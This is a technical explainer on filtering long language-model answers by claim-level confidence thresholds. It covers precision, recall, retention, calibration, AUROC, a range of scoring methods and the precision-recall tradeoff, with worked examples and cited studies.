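# Trading recall for precision in long AI-written answers: claim-level confidence thresholds, training penalties and measurement

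## Long answers as sets of claims that can be right or wrong

Claim-level confidence filtering is a way to make long answers from large language models more reliable. These models learn from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to questions. When someone requests a biography or an account of a medical treatment, the model may write several paragraphs, which often mix true and false statements. A filter splits the answer into short statements, estimates the probability that each is correct, and removes those whose probability is too low. The remaining answer is usually more accurate, but it is shorter and leaves out some true statements.

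Two controls affect how much recall is traded for precision. The training penalty, ε, is a fixed amount that developers subtract from the reward for every claim the model makes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which outputs earn rewards. The confidence threshold, τ, is a cut-off that the user chooses when the model is in use, and the system removes or flags every claim that scores below it.

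### Origins

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the study of withholding uncertain answers back to 1970 and to papers by Chow and Hellman. C. K. Chow's paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), concerned machines that sort patterns into classes, such as optical page readers. Chow's rule accepts the most probable class if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the item and leaves it for a rescan or a human inspector. If the rule uses the true probabilities, the error rate never exceeds t, and no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections. Chow acknowledged that rejection also discards some answers that would have been correct, and that this tradeoff gets worse as the error rate falls.

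Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made claim-by-claim scoring of long answers standard with *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators break each text into "atomic facts", and had other annotators check each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those numbers are now out of date, but successors such as SAFE and VeriScore still use the basic procedure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that researchers still lack a common setup for comparing methods that try to raise such scores.

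### Why one label does not suit a long answer

Suppose each statement in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being correct. ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study averaged about 35 atomic facts, and only about one in six answers of that length would be free of error. A grader who marks whole answers right or wrong would fail the rest, giving a biography with one wrong date the same mark as a complete fabrication. Min and colleagues give an example of two answers, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10.0%. Both score zero under a rule that requires support for every fact.

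In ChatGPT's answers, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so many sentences can't be graded simply as right or wrong. Adding a third label for partial support doesn't help much, because graders can reasonably disagree about when to use it. A graded score for the whole answer tends to reward staying on topic. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of question answering from sources that contain planted falsehoods, reports that answer-level scoring can hide a wrong year, place or role in a long text that is otherwise on topic. Claim-level scoring is more sensitive to those errors.

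Confidence scores have the same difficulty, because reliability varies within an answer. In the 2023 biographies, facts later in the text were markedly less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three systems. Liu and Wang argue in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) that a single confidence score is therefore insufficient for a long answer. A reader told only that an answer is "60% reliable" cannot tell which sentences to ignore.

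The basic unit is the atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information and that someone can check by itself. "She was a French physicist born in 1867" contains at least three: her nationality, her profession and her year of birth. Each claim gets a label z, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. In practice, the label usually comes from a verifier, a system that checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The verifier is most often a language model with access to search results or documents.

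Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind this way of counting claims: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but answers about contested questions do not. Researchers also still dispute where one claim ends and the next begins. A list of claims also loses the answer's structure. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping, so a set of instructions would pass with two steps swapped as long as each step was correct.

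Another problem is that z = 0 often means "no support found", which is weaker than "false". *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the articles moved from the starting subjects to more obscure ones, the share of claims that the audit could confirm as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share it found false stayed under 2%. Nearly all of the decline came from claims that the audit could not verify. A binary label that counts these claims as errors will show a large drop in accuracy, even though the evidence mainly shows a drop in Wikipedia's coverage.

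### An example with ten claims

Suppose a model's answer contains ten atomic claims. Each has a confidence score p, a number from 0 to 1 that should track how likely the claim is to be correct. A verifier, assumed in this example to make no mistakes, has labelled each claim.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence p | .99 | .95 | .95 | .90 | .85 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .30 |
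| Correct z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There is also a reference set, a list of the facts that a good answer to this question should contain. It has 12 entries, and each of the six correct claims matches exactly one of them. (Someone has to compile such a list, which is a hard problem of its own.)

### Precision, recall and retention

Factual precision is the share of the claims in an answer that are correct. For an answer with N claims,

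$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i ,$$

which is 6/10 here. Some papers call the same quantity factual accuracy.

A model can raise its precision by writing less or by declining to answer (abstention). Min and colleagues computed their 2023 precision scores only over the prompts that a system answered, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts it was given. Counting each refusal as a zero would have lowered ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%. Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. When the same team automatically scored a further 500 biographies per model, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, but GPT-4 supplied about 61 facts per answer and ChatGPT about 37.

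Counting facts is still not quite the right remedy, because an answer can be long, accurate and beside the point. One biography of Mary I of England in the study was accurate almost throughout and never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Factual recall addresses that gap. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define it as the share of the facts in a reference set F that the answer covers:

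$$\text{recall} = \frac{\#\{f \in F : \text{the answer covers } f\}}{|F|} .$$

In the example, recall is 6/12. The answer omits half of what a good answer should contain, and checking its ten claims would not reveal the omissions.

Filtering calls for one more quantity. Retention is the share of the original answer's correct claims that survive a threshold τ:

$$\text{retention}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i z_i \,\mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i z_i} ,$$

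where the bracket counts 1 if the claim's score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses the name "true claim recall" for it, and that name invites confusion with factual recall. The denominators differ. Retention compares the filtered answer with the correct claims that the model originally made (six), and recall compares it with everything a good answer should contain (twelve). Before any filtering, retention is 6/6 by definition while recall is 6/12. A paper can truthfully report that its filter keeps 95% of the correct claims even if the answers were badly incomplete to begin with. Deleting claims can never bring in a missing fact, so the recall of the unfiltered answer is a ceiling on what any threshold can achieve.

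### Calibration

A filter is only as good as its scores, and there are two different ways for scores to be good. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of all the claims that score 0.8, 80% are correct. In symbols,

$$P(z = 1 \mid p) = p \quad \text{for every value of } p .$$

Ten claims are too few to test this, so researchers pool claims from many answers. They sort the claims into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with its share of correct claims, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), and zero is best. The ten claims in the example, split into two bins of five, can still illustrate the arithmetic. The five highest scores average .928 and four of those claims are correct, a gap of .128. The five lowest average .50 and two are correct, a gap of .10. The ECE is therefore .114, and the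 scores are too high in both bins.

The result of this test can depend heavily on whether researchers run it on claims or on whole answers. Suppose a model gives each of the six correct claims a score of .50 and each of the four false ones .75. The average score is .60 and so is the precision, so the confidence is exactly right for the answer as a whole. But deleting the lowest-scoring claims would remove the correct ones first and lower the precision.

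Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared calibration error for whole answers and individual claims in models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the error was generally larger for claims. One of the wider gaps was in biographies written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. The experimenters showed the model each claim with its surrounding context and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as the confidence score. The calibration error was 8.3 percentage points for whole answers and 24.8 for individual claims. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may well be better calibrated, but errors can cancel within an answer for any model.

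### Ranking, and why it can diverge from calibration

The other way for scores to be good is to put correct claims above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the name is less helpful than the bet described in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Draw one correct and one false item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. With $n_1$ correct claims and $n_0$ false ones, and half credit for ties,

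$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big) .$$

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Three correct claims score above the false claim at .90, five score above the one at .60, and all six score above each of those at .40 and .30. That makes 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 wins, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about .83.

Calibration depends on the values of the scores, while AUROC depends only on their order, so either can be excellent while the other is poor. Two changes to the example show this. The first replaces all ten scores with .60, the answer's precision, and the second halves each of the original scores. The table also gives the Brier score, the average of $(p_i - z_i)^2$, for which lower is better.

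| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .114 | .179 | .83 |
| All equal to .60 | 0 | .240 | .50 |
| Original, halved | .243 | .248 | .83 |

The flat scores have a perfect ECE but contain no information about which claims to remove. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. Halving scores ruins their calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, because no change that preserves the order of the scores can affect it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) makes this point about methods that recalibrate scores after training.

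For this reason, Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC than on ECE or the Brier score, arguing that the latter two can reward a model for predicting the average. This is clearly right for ECE. It is less obvious for the Brier score, which does credit good ordering, and the original scores beat the flat ones, .179 to .240. But the halved scores, which order the claims exactly as well as the originals, do slightly worse than the flat ones, so someone choosing between those two by Brier score alone would pick the flat scores, which cannot filter anything.

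A threshold also uses only the order of the scores, so if every score and τ are halved, the same claims survive. Calibration matters when someone has to choose τ without labelled examples to test it on, because reading 0.8 as "right four times in five" relies on the values themselves. With the halved scores, a threshold of 0.8 would delete the entire answer.

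## Where the confidence score of a claim comes from

A filter needs scores that rank correct claims above false ones. These scores can come from the probabilities the model gave the words it chose, from asking the model how sure it is, from having it answer again several times, or from the activity inside the network. They differ a lot in how much compute they need, and the ones that need the most are often not the best. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests many of these scores on the same set of answers, but leaves out token probabilities and probes of the network's internal activity.

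### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Recording these probabilities costs almost nothing, as long as the developer gives access to them. To score a claim, a program finds the k tokens in the answer that express it and combines their probabilities, for example as a geometric mean:

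$$p = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(t_j \mid \text{all text before } t_j)\Big)^{1/k}$$

Perplexity, the form that papers usually report, is the inverse of the geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities. Suppose a claim covers four tokens with probabilities .99, .99, .99 and .30, and the last one is a year. The geometric mean is .73, so the three predictable tokens largely hide the uncertainty about the year. Maximum token entropy avoids this by using only the token at which the model's probabilities were most spread out. But probabilities can also be spread across two good wordings of a true statement. Claim-conditioned probability is meant to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, by focusing on the tokens that carry the meaning and on the probabilities of their alternatives.

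None of these does very well on long answers. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested all three on five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Average AUROC was .62 to .65 on biographies. On LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, it was .53 to .55, barely above chance.

Part of the weakness could come from verifiers that label claims wrongly. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided such errors by using tasks with long answers that a program can compute, such as multiplying two matrices. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.5. Even with correct labels, many models had an AUROC between .45 and .70 for individual units, such as matrix entries, within a single answer. Token probabilities still beat stated confidence on both ranking and calibration. The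 test doesn't show how well these models would rank the claims in a biography, because matrix entries aren't facts about the world.

In the same experiment, Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They reported that reasoning improved precision by 78.2% but worsened AUROC by 23.3%, which means the models made fewer errors but their confidence scores were worse at identifying the errors that remained. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so filters based on these scores would work less well if this also holds for factual claims.

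### Confidence that the model states

The simplest approach is to ask the model to write a number next to each claim as it answers, or to rate each claim afterwards. Bouchard and colleagues offered the model six phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". A variant called P(True) uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "True", which again requires access to token probabilities. Asking takes one short call per claim, or no extra call if the model writes the scores along with the answer. Developers can also train a model to state better numbers, as Liu and Wang do.

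A model's self-reported confidence depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to 99 trivia questions fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. Scores moved by .043 to .084 on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of .8, so a filter set at that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

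How well stated confidence matches accuracy also depends on the size of the model. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, models rated the claims in biographies they had written from 0 to 10. The calibration error was 41.5 percentage points for the Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters and 11.4 for the one with 72 billion. AUROC improved much less, from .64 to .72.

Meyer and colleagues also ran a small audit of biographies. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the scores, and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15. That left 83 supported claims, 5 contradicted ones and 12 that could not be settled from the article. Mean confidence was .919 on the supported claims and .830 on the contradicted ones,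 and the AUROC was .884.

That AUROC is much higher than the .58 to .69 that stated confidence achieved in the larger comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. But five errors are too few to show that newer models' stated confidence is better at separating false claims from true ones. AUROC here is the average, over the five false claims, of the share of supported claims that scored higher, so moving one false claim from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by .20. One of the five false claims had a confidence of at least .90, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Meyer and colleagues also hand-checked only the claims marked as contradicted, so false claims that the judge had accepted would still count as supported. A model that has to produce just five claims can also choose safe ones, which it can't do throughout a long answer. Meyer and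 colleagues call the result descriptive.

### Agreement across sampled answers

A model that knows a fact will probably repeat it when it answers the same prompt again. If it invented the fact, it may well invent a different one next time. To use this, a system samples m further answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and checks whether each one supports the claim c. The check usually falls to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's score is the average entailment probability:

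$$p(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } c)$$

If five samples give .96, .92, .90, .08 and .04, the score is their average, .58. With ten samples, the method needs ten extra answers and one call to split the original answer into claims. If the answer has 25 claims, the NLI model makes 250 comparisons, which take little compute. The method doesn't need access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

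The formula counts a sample against the claim if the sample doesn't mention it. Ignoring such samples ranks claims much worse, even though a second biography may simply cover other events. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, counting only the samples that support or contradict the claim lowered the AUROC on Llama 3 8B's biographies from .83 to .64. Apparently, a claim's absence from other samples is good evidence that the model made it up.

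Agreement between samples is imperfect evidence that a claim is true, though. In the same experiments, average agreement was lowest in the middle of answers, probably because general remarks at the beginning and end ("[a person] is famous") recur from sample to sample, while the middle covers different specifics each time. A filter that uses agreement will therefore tend to keep bland claims and delete informative ones, even when they are true.

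The opposite failure occurs when the model repeats an error in every sample, because comparing the samples then cannot expose it. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash gave nine wrong answers, and all three extra samples matched the wrong answer in four of those cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, all three matched in two of eight cases.

### Graphs of claims and samples

A more elaborate version of agreement takes into account which samples support a claim as well as how many. The system splits every sample into claims, merges the duplicates, and draws a graph with one node per claim and one per answer. An edge joins a claim to each answer that entails it. The score is then some measure of how central the claim is. For closeness centrality, with n distinct claims and m answers, it is

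$$p(c) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq c} d(c, v)}$$

where d(c, v) is the number of edges on the shortest path from the claim to node v. The numerator is the smallest value that the sum below it can have. If every answer entails the claim, all m answers are one step away and the other n − 1 claims are two steps away, so the score is 1. A claim that appears only in an unusual answer, one that shares little with the rest, is further from everything and scores lower.

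Splitting and merging m samples takes about 3m + 1 extra language model calls, or 31 for ten samples, compared with 11 for plain agreement. Since the graph contains the same samples, an error that all of them repeat will still look well supported.

### Questions generated from claims

Repeated errors often have a common cause. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Further samples agree closely because each one follows from the same initial mistake. But when the researchers asked only about the person's profession in a separate session, the model's answers were inconsistent.

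One way to score a claim is to turn it into a question, ask it several times without the surrounding text, and measure how well the answers agree. This takes many extra model calls, about 176 for a response with 25 claims if each claim gets one question and each question gets six answers. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, this method performed worst of the main approaches, with a best AUROC of .62 to .65 on biographies and .56 to .59 on science and geography.

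They explain the failure with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The obvious question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several correct answers, so a model that says "comedian" once and "presenter" the next time looks unsure even though both answers are right. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question reveals it. The full sentence with all five professions is easier to handle, because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. The problem therefore comes from splitting sentences into atomic claims, which is useful for filtering.

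Another weakness of this score is that it compares the model's replies only with one another, not with the claim. If the long answer says that someone was born in 1867 but the model replies "1868" every time it is asked the question, the claim still gets a high score.

Fan and colleagues instead have the model estimate how far its short answers to the questions contradict the claim and the claims before it, then adjust the ordinary agreement score accordingly. This should handle Ryan's case better, because "comedian" does not contradict "actor". Across six models, the method raised average AUROC from .833 to .864 on biographies and from .723 to .740 on LongFact. These gains are small, and the method uses about 47% more tokens than a graph-based one.

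### Five models and ten samples

Bouchard and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 new questions, 100 each on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt they collected one original answer and ten samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each objective claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. GPT-4o regraded a balanced subset and agreed with Gemini's labels on 89% to 92% of the claims.

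The table gives the range across the five models. The call counts assume an answer with 25 claims and exclude any calls for rewriting the answer after filtering.

| Score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (entailment) | .72–.79 | .67–.72 | .10–.15 | 11 |
| Closeness centrality | .73–.80 | .66–.71 | .09–.21 | 31 |
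| PageRank centrality | .69–.77 | .66–.72 | .63–.78 | 31 |
| Stated confidence | .59–.69 | .58–.65 | .09–.23 | about 26 |
| Questions (non-contradiction) | .62–.65 | .55–.59 | .17–.29 | about 176 |

The best claim-level AUROC in each of the ten settings ranged from .67 to .80, so even the best score ranked the false claim higher in a fifth to a third of pairs of one correct and one false claim. Deleting low-scoring claims still raised accuracy in every setting. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with an AUROC of at most .716.

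A graph-based score did best in eight of ten settings, but always by less than .01, and plain agreement did best in the other two, so the graph hardly seems worth computing. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of agreement by .05 to .07, but going beyond five typically added less than .01. Five samples and six extra calls therefore give nearly all of the benefit, which is also what Bouchard and colleagues recommend. But they chose the science and geography subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and results may differ for obscure subjects.

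Combining two kinds of score may do better than refining one. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that agreement and self-ratings correlate only weakly, so each can catch some errors that the other misses. A weighted combination, tuned on separate labelled data, raised the AUROC on Llama 3 8B's biographies from .83 to .85 and cut the calibration error from 10.0 points to 4.1. Meyer and colleagues took a plain average of stated confidence and agreement and found no reliable benefit, but they had only eight or nine errors per model, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

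### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether the text is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used about the simplest possible form. For token i with activations $h_i$, the probability that it belongs to a false entity is

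$$q_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b. An entity is a name, date, citation or similar item, and its score is the highest $q_i$ among its tokens. A confidence score in the sense used here would be one minus that.

Running the probe takes almost no compute, and it can flag an error while the model is still writing. Most of the effort goes into the training labels, which Obeso and colleagues produced by having Claude 4 Sonnet look up entities on the web. On LongFact answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of .87, and a version that also slightly adjusts the model's weights reached .90. Perplexity, token entropy and a measure of agreement in meaning across samples all scored about .71. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC .02 to .04 lower.

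These are the best figures for any score on long answers here, but they are for entities rather than claims. A sentence can state a false connection between two real people without containing a false entity. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Even the better probe found only 72% of the false entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones.

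*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring claims, using two probes on Gemma 3 12B. One finds spans of text that make a checkable statement, and the other estimates the probability that the statement is false. The paper reports that these probabilities closely match how often the statements are actually false.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a contrary result. In its tests, simple measures of output confidence detected errors better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters, and the probes' only remaining advantage was that they work before the model has written anything. The kind of text may explain some of the disagreement. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues also found token entropy slightly ahead of the linear probe, .94 to .92, but on long answers from the same model the probe led by .85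 to .74. Their probes trained only on short answers also did about .10 worse on long ones. So the case for using probes on long answers is fairly good, provided that the probes are trained on labeled long answers.

### Ranking for the filter, calibration for the reader

PageRank, one of the graph scores in the table, ranks claims well but is very poorly calibrated. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had an AUROC of .77 and an ECE of .71. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, which here had roughly 75 nodes, so a typical claim scores about .01 even though 72% of the claims were correct. Such scores can still work for a filter, which uses only their order, but they would mislead a reader who saw ".01" next to a true statement.

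Self-ratings can be more useful than agreement for a reader who sees every claim with its score, such as a doctor deciding which claims to look up. On LongFact answers from Llama 3 8B, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a calibration error of 3.5 points and an AUROC of .67 for self-ratings, compared with 8.5 points and .77 for agreement. The lower calibration error means that the self-rated percentages better match how often claims are correct. Agreement's higher AUROC still makes it the better score for deleting claims.

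If developers can't have both good ranking and good calibration, they should usually prioritize ranking, because calibration is easier to repair. With some labelled claims, they can map each score to how often claims with that score turn out to be correct. However, Amit and colleagues found that sorting scores into bins and giving each bin its observed accuracy produced the lowest calibration error but harmed the ranking. Claims in the same bin get the same score, so a threshold can't separate them.

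AUROC also depends on which claims are compared. If researchers pool claims from many answers, a score can do well just because it is high for easy subjects and low for obscure ones. Amit and colleagues therefore also calculate AUROC within each answer. A score that differs only between subjects would make a filter delete most of one biography and leave another untouched, without finding the errors in either.

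Poor calibration also makes a threshold specific to the score it was chosen for. Bouchard and colleagues tuned thresholds on Llama 4 Maverick's claims to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and retention. For agreement scores on biographies, the threshold tuned for those scores gave an F1 of .840, while one tuned for closeness centrality gave .757. Keeping the same score and moving the threshold between the two datasets lowered F1 by at most .028. However, keeping every claim would give an F1 of about .81 on the biographies and .85 on the other questions, so the test is weak evidence about thresholds strict enough to remove most errors.

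## Removing the claims below a threshold

A filter turns confidence scores into a shorter answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the finished answer into atomic claims.
2. One of the scoring methods gives each claim a confidence score p.
3. The system keeps every claim with p ≥ τ and removes the others.
4. A language model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous prose.

Bouchard and colleagues call this procedure "uncertainty-aware decoding" and credit it to a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues. The name is slightly misleading, because decoding normally means producing the text, and the filter runs only after the text is complete. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv call deleting low-scoring claims "selective redaction" in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026). A system can instead highlight those claims and let the reader decide what to do with them.

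Bouchard and colleagues keep only claims that score strictly above τ. With finely graded scores this makes no practical difference, but at τ = 1 it would delete the whole answer, even if the model had given half of its claims a score of 1.00. A system also needs a rule for answers in which no claim reaches τ. Returning nothing is a form of abstention, and leaving empty answers out of the average can make a strict threshold look better than it is, just as leaving out refusals raised ChatGPT's score in 2023.

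### The ten claims at five thresholds

The table filters the ten-claim answer from the first section, whose reference set has 12 facts.

| Threshold τ | Claims kept | Precision | Retention | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6/10 = .60 | 6/6 | 6/12 |
| .55 | 7 | 5/7 = .71 | 5/6 | 5/12 |
| .80 | 5 | 4/5 = .80 | 4/6 | 4/12 |
| .88 | 4 | 3/4 = .75 | 3/6 | 3/12 |
| .92 | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 | 3/12 |

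Raising τ usually increases precision and lowers recall, but raising it from .80 to .88 lowers both. The only claim that scores between those thresholds is claim 5, which is correct. Removing it lowers recall, and it also lowers precision because the false claim at .90 is now one of four claims instead of one of five. Raising τ to .92 removes that false claim without lowering recall. For this answer, .80 is better than .88 on both measures, but a user without the labels cannot know this.

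The best of the other thresholds depends on how much the user minds errors and omissions. Papers that report a single number often use F1@K, which combines precision with recall measured against a target of K facts.

### What calibrated scores guarantee

Dips like the one at .88 average out over many claims if the scores are calibrated. Pool the claims from a large number of answers. A claim with score p is then correct with probability p, so the expected precision of the surviving claims equals their average score:

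$$E[z \mid p \ge \tau] = E\big[\,E[z \mid p]\;\big|\;p \ge \tau\,\big] = E[p \mid p \ge \tau] \ge \tau .$$

The final inequality holds because every surviving score is at least τ.

Expected precision also never falls as τ rises. Raising the threshold from τ to a higher value τ′ removes only claims that score below τ′, and the claims that remain all score at least τ′. The removed claims therefore have a lower average score than the remaining ones, so removing them cannot reduce the overall average. This second result holds even without calibration, as long as claims with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as claims with lower ones.

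Removing claims can lower recall but can't raise it, because the remaining claims are a subset of the original ones and the reference set doesn't change. Recall stays the same only if every deleted claim was false, irrelevant or redundant.

Calibrated scores also show how many correct claims are lost for each false one removed. Cutting a claim with score p removes, on average, p correct claims and 1 − p false ones. At a score of .5, the filter loses one correct claim for every false one it removes. At .8 it loses four, and at .9 nine. Someone who raises τ from .8 to .9 is implicitly treating an error as at least four times as bad as omitting a correct claim.

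The guarantee holds only for the pool of claims as a whole. Claims about obscure subjects can be correct less often than their scores indicate, provided that claims about famous subjects are correct often enough to balance them out. Real scores are often poorly calibrated even across the whole pool, so developers may prefer to choose τ using labelled answers.

### What better ranking buys

How much precision a filter gains for a given loss of recall depends on how well the scores rank the claims. A simple model makes the connection with AUROC. Suppose that the scores of false claims follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of correct claims follow the same distribution shifted up by d. These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but a filter uses only their order, so stretching the scale is harmless. The difference between a correct claim's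 score and a false claim's score has mean d and standard deviation √2, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Now place τ at the average score of the correct claims, so that half of them survive. A false claim survives with probability Φ(−d). If a share π of all claims was correct before filtering,

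$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.5\,\pi}{0.5\,\pi + (1-\pi)\,\Phi(-d)} .$$

The table uses π = .78. Its last column repeats the calculation with a lower threshold, which keeps 80% of the correct claims.

| AUROC | d | False claims that survive when half the correct ones do | Precision, half of correct claims kept | Precision, 80% of correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 0 | 50% | .78 | .78 |
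| .667 | 0.61 | 27% | .87 | .83 |
| .80 | 1.19 | 12% | .94 | .89 |
| .90 | 1.81 | 3% | .98 | .94 |

If the threshold removes the same share of correct claims, raising the confidence score's AUROC from .667 to .80 cuts the error rate from about 13% to 6%. A developer can also use better ranking to keep more correct claims. At a precision of .94, a score with an AUROC of .90 keeps 80% of the correct claims, while a score with an AUROC of .80 keeps only half.

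Filtering lowers precision when the confidence score's AUROC is below .50. Goren and colleagues measured an AUROC of .35 when gpt-oss-120b used the P(True) score described earlier to judge claims in biographies it had written. In the model above, keeping half of the correct claims with such a score would lower precision from .78 to about .71.

An experiment by Bouchard and colleagues allows a rough check of the model. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct, and the best scores had an AUROC of about .80. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy to about 90%, and the model predicts about 89% from these inputs. One match doesn't show that scores generally follow this pattern, but it suggests that the table is roughly accurate.

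More than half of the claims the filter removed from those biographies were correct, even though this setting had the highest AUROC of the ten in the study. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were correct and 28 false. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were correct and 5 false, so it deleted about 27 correct claims and 23 false ones.

### Scores that cluster

The calculation above assumes that scores spread smoothly along the scale. If a model gives only k different scores, the user can get only k non-empty versions of the answer by changing the threshold.

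Scores that models state in words or numbers are especially prone to this. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* describes a benchmark of five models in which stated confidences were too high and clustered near the top of the scale. Clustering also limited a filter in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, where Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B look for links between the general requirements for a software system and the detailed requirements that implement them. The model gave each proposed link a confidence score, and a threshold removed the weaker links, just as it would remove claims. The scores clustered at .90, .95 and 1.00, so thresholds below .90 changed almost nothing. The strictest threshold, 1.00, raised precision from .187 to .338 and lowered recall from .392 to .287. This trade is worthwhile for some purposes, but the user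 has only a few settings to choose from.

In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), a judge model graded search agents' answers and rated its own confidence as 0, 1 or 2. All 14,400 ratings were 2, so a threshold on them would keep either everything or nothing. According to the paper, comparing a short answer with a reference is usually easy, so high confidence may often have been reasonable.

### One threshold across systems and kinds of claim

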